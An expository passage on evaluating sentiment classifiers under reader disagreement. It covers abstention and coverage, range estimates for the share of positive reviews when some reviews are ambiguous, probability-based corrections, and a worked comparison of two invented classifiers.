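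A classifier doesn't have to label every review. The developer can set a threshold and have it abstain when its top probability is lower. Coverage is the share of reviews it still labels. In the example set, a classifier that knows how readers divide could make this trade:

| Reviews it abstains on | Coverage | Match with a random reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% |
| 60-40 | 85% | 94% |
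| 60-40 and 80-20 | 60% | 100% |

Real classifiers gain less from abstaining because their probabilities are less reliable. Kang and Mussmann found that excess cost generally fell as their models abstained more, but which of two training methods worked better could depend on coverage. On photographs of injured turkeys, weighting the training examples by cost helped when the model labeled more than about 70 percent of the images and hurt when it labeled fewer than half. Developers should therefore compare classifiers at the same coverage rather than the same threshold, since some models are much more confident than others and the same threshold can produce very different coverage.

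The threshold should come from separate data, because choosing it on the test set inflates the result. The report should also give coverage for each class, because a classifier that abstains on most neutral reviews can reach high accuracy on the rest, much as classifiers did on benchmarks that left neutral reviews out.

How to handle the remaining reviews depends on why they are uncertain. A careful person can label a difficult review correctly, but sending an ambiguous one to a single person gains nothing. If readers split 60-40 on a review, a randomly chosen person matches another reader 52 percent of the time, while the classifier's best guess matches 60 percent of the time. Ambiguous reviews need more votes or a new rule.

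### Estimating the share of positive reviews

Many users of a sentiment classifier care less about any one review than about an overall figure, such as the share of reviews that are positive. If the classifier forces every ambiguous review into one class, that figure looks more exact than it is.

Nakamura and colleagues calculate a range instead. Let Y_i be 1 if review i is positive and 0 if not, and let A_i be 1 if the review is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. The positive share of N reviews is the sum of two parts:

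(1/N) Σ (1 − A_i) Y_i + (1/N) Σ A_i Y_i

The first part is the share of reviews that are clearly positive. The second part is undefined because an ambiguous review has no single correct Y_i. But each Y_i must be 0 or 1, so the second part lies between 0 and the share of ambiguous reviews. If 55 percent of reviews are clearly positive and 15 percent are ambiguous, the positive share is between 55 and 70 percent.

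A review counts as ambiguous here only if it could defensibly be positive, so one that is ambiguous between neutral and negative is clearly not positive. Unlike a margin of error, the range won't narrow with more reviews, only with a clearer codebook.

Nobody can check a large collection for ambiguity by hand, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between language models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample that people read. Suppose the models' labels suggest that 58 percent of all reviews are clearly positive and 11 percent are ambiguous. People then read 200 random reviews:

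| | Models, all reviews | Models, the 200 | People, the 200 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | 58% | 57% | 54% | 58 + (54 − 57) = 55% |
| Ambiguous | 11% | 10% | 14% | 11 + (14 − 10) = 15% |

The people judging the reviews should call a review ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second reading. Calling a clear review ambiguous only widens the range of possible scores, but missing an ambiguous one can make the range too narrow. Both ends of the range also have sampling error.

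Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. Of the 200 speech segments they read, 24 were ambiguous. They asked how far the study's regression results could move if the ambiguous segments were given whichever labels pushed the results furthest up or down. The range was wide enough to reverse the sign of an estimated effect, while methods that gave every segment one label produced much more precise estimates.

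Such a range can be too pessimistic when it compares groups. Suppose one restaurant branch has 55 percent clearly positive reviews and 15 percent ambiguous ones, and another has 62 and 8 percent. Their ranges are 55 to 70 and 62 to 70, so the first branch could have the higher share, but only if we count more of the ambiguous reviews as positive for the first branch than for the second. If all the ambiguous reviews depend on the same question, such as whether implied thanks count as praise, a single rule applies to both branches. They tie at 70 percent if the ambiguous reviews count as positive, and the second branch leads by 62 to 55 percent if they don't.

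A company that wants to know how readers take its reviews could average over readers instead. If readers split 60 to 40 in favor of positive on the ambiguous 15 percent, they would on average call 55 + 9 = 64 percent of the reviews positive. Nakamura and colleagues object that this replaces the original quantity with a new one, which depends on how much weight each reading gets. That is a problem under a prescriptive codebook, but under a descriptive one the company wants the new quantity.

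Another approach keeps a model's probabilities instead of forcing each text into a class. A review with a 55 percent probability of being positive adds 0.55 to the count of positive reviews instead of 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* compared how well the two approaches estimated differences in each category's share between groups, such as news outlets or platforms. It tested three language models on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. Using the probabilities directly gave smaller errors than forced labels in only five of nine comparisons.

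After a correction based on a few hundred human labels, the probabilities had lower error than forced labels in all nine comparisons. The simplest correction adds the average gap between human labels and model output in the labeled sample to the model's estimate for the whole collection. The probabilities reduced the error by 3 to 21 percent with this correction and by 0.6 to 4 percent with a more elaborate one.

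Correcting estimates with a small sample adds noise. On the protest reports, the uncorrected estimates were more accurate than the corrected ones for all three models. A developer can't know in advance which will be more accurate, because measuring a model's bias requires human labels. The method also treats one human label per text as the truth, so it makes an estimate more precise but doesn't show how much the estimate depends on ambiguous reviews.

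### Two classifiers and several winners

Suppose a developer tests two classifiers on 1,000 reviews that divide readers as in the example set. Each review has 100 votes, enough to make the majority label fairly certain. Classifier A, trained on majority labels, gives its chosen label a probability of 0.90 on every review. Classifier B, trained on soft labels, gives its chosen label 0.95 on the unanimous reviews, 0.80 on the 80-20 reviews and 0.60 on the 60-40 reviews. These figures are invented, and B's probabilities match reader disagreement more closely than a real classifier's would.

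| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 600 unanimous reviews | 96% | 98% | B |
| Accuracy, 250 reviews at 80-20 | 90% | 86% | A |
| Accuracy, 150 reviews at 60-40 | 70% | 60% | A |
| Accuracy, all reviews | 90.6% | 89.3% | A |
| Ordinary calibration error | 0.006 | 0.033 | A |
| Match with a random reader | 84.2% | 84.5% | B |
| Overlap with the votes | 0.83 | 0.93 | B |
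| Normalized excess cost | 5.1% | 4.0% | B |
| Accuracy at 85% coverage | 90.6% | 94.5% | B |

A has the higher accuracy, but by only 13 reviews, which could easily be chance unless the two classifiers make nearly the same mistakes. B has the lower excess cost because it makes half as many mistakes on unanimous reviews. B can also abstain on the 60-40 reviews, while A gains nothing from abstaining because its confidence is the same for every review and can't be used to identify the doubtful ones.

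The developer can't choose between A and B without knowing why readers split. If the 60-40 reviews are difficult and the majority is right, A's ten-point lead on them reflects skill, and accuracy is the better score. If the reviews are ambiguous, A is only better at guessing which label slightly more readers chose, and B's probabilities are more useful.
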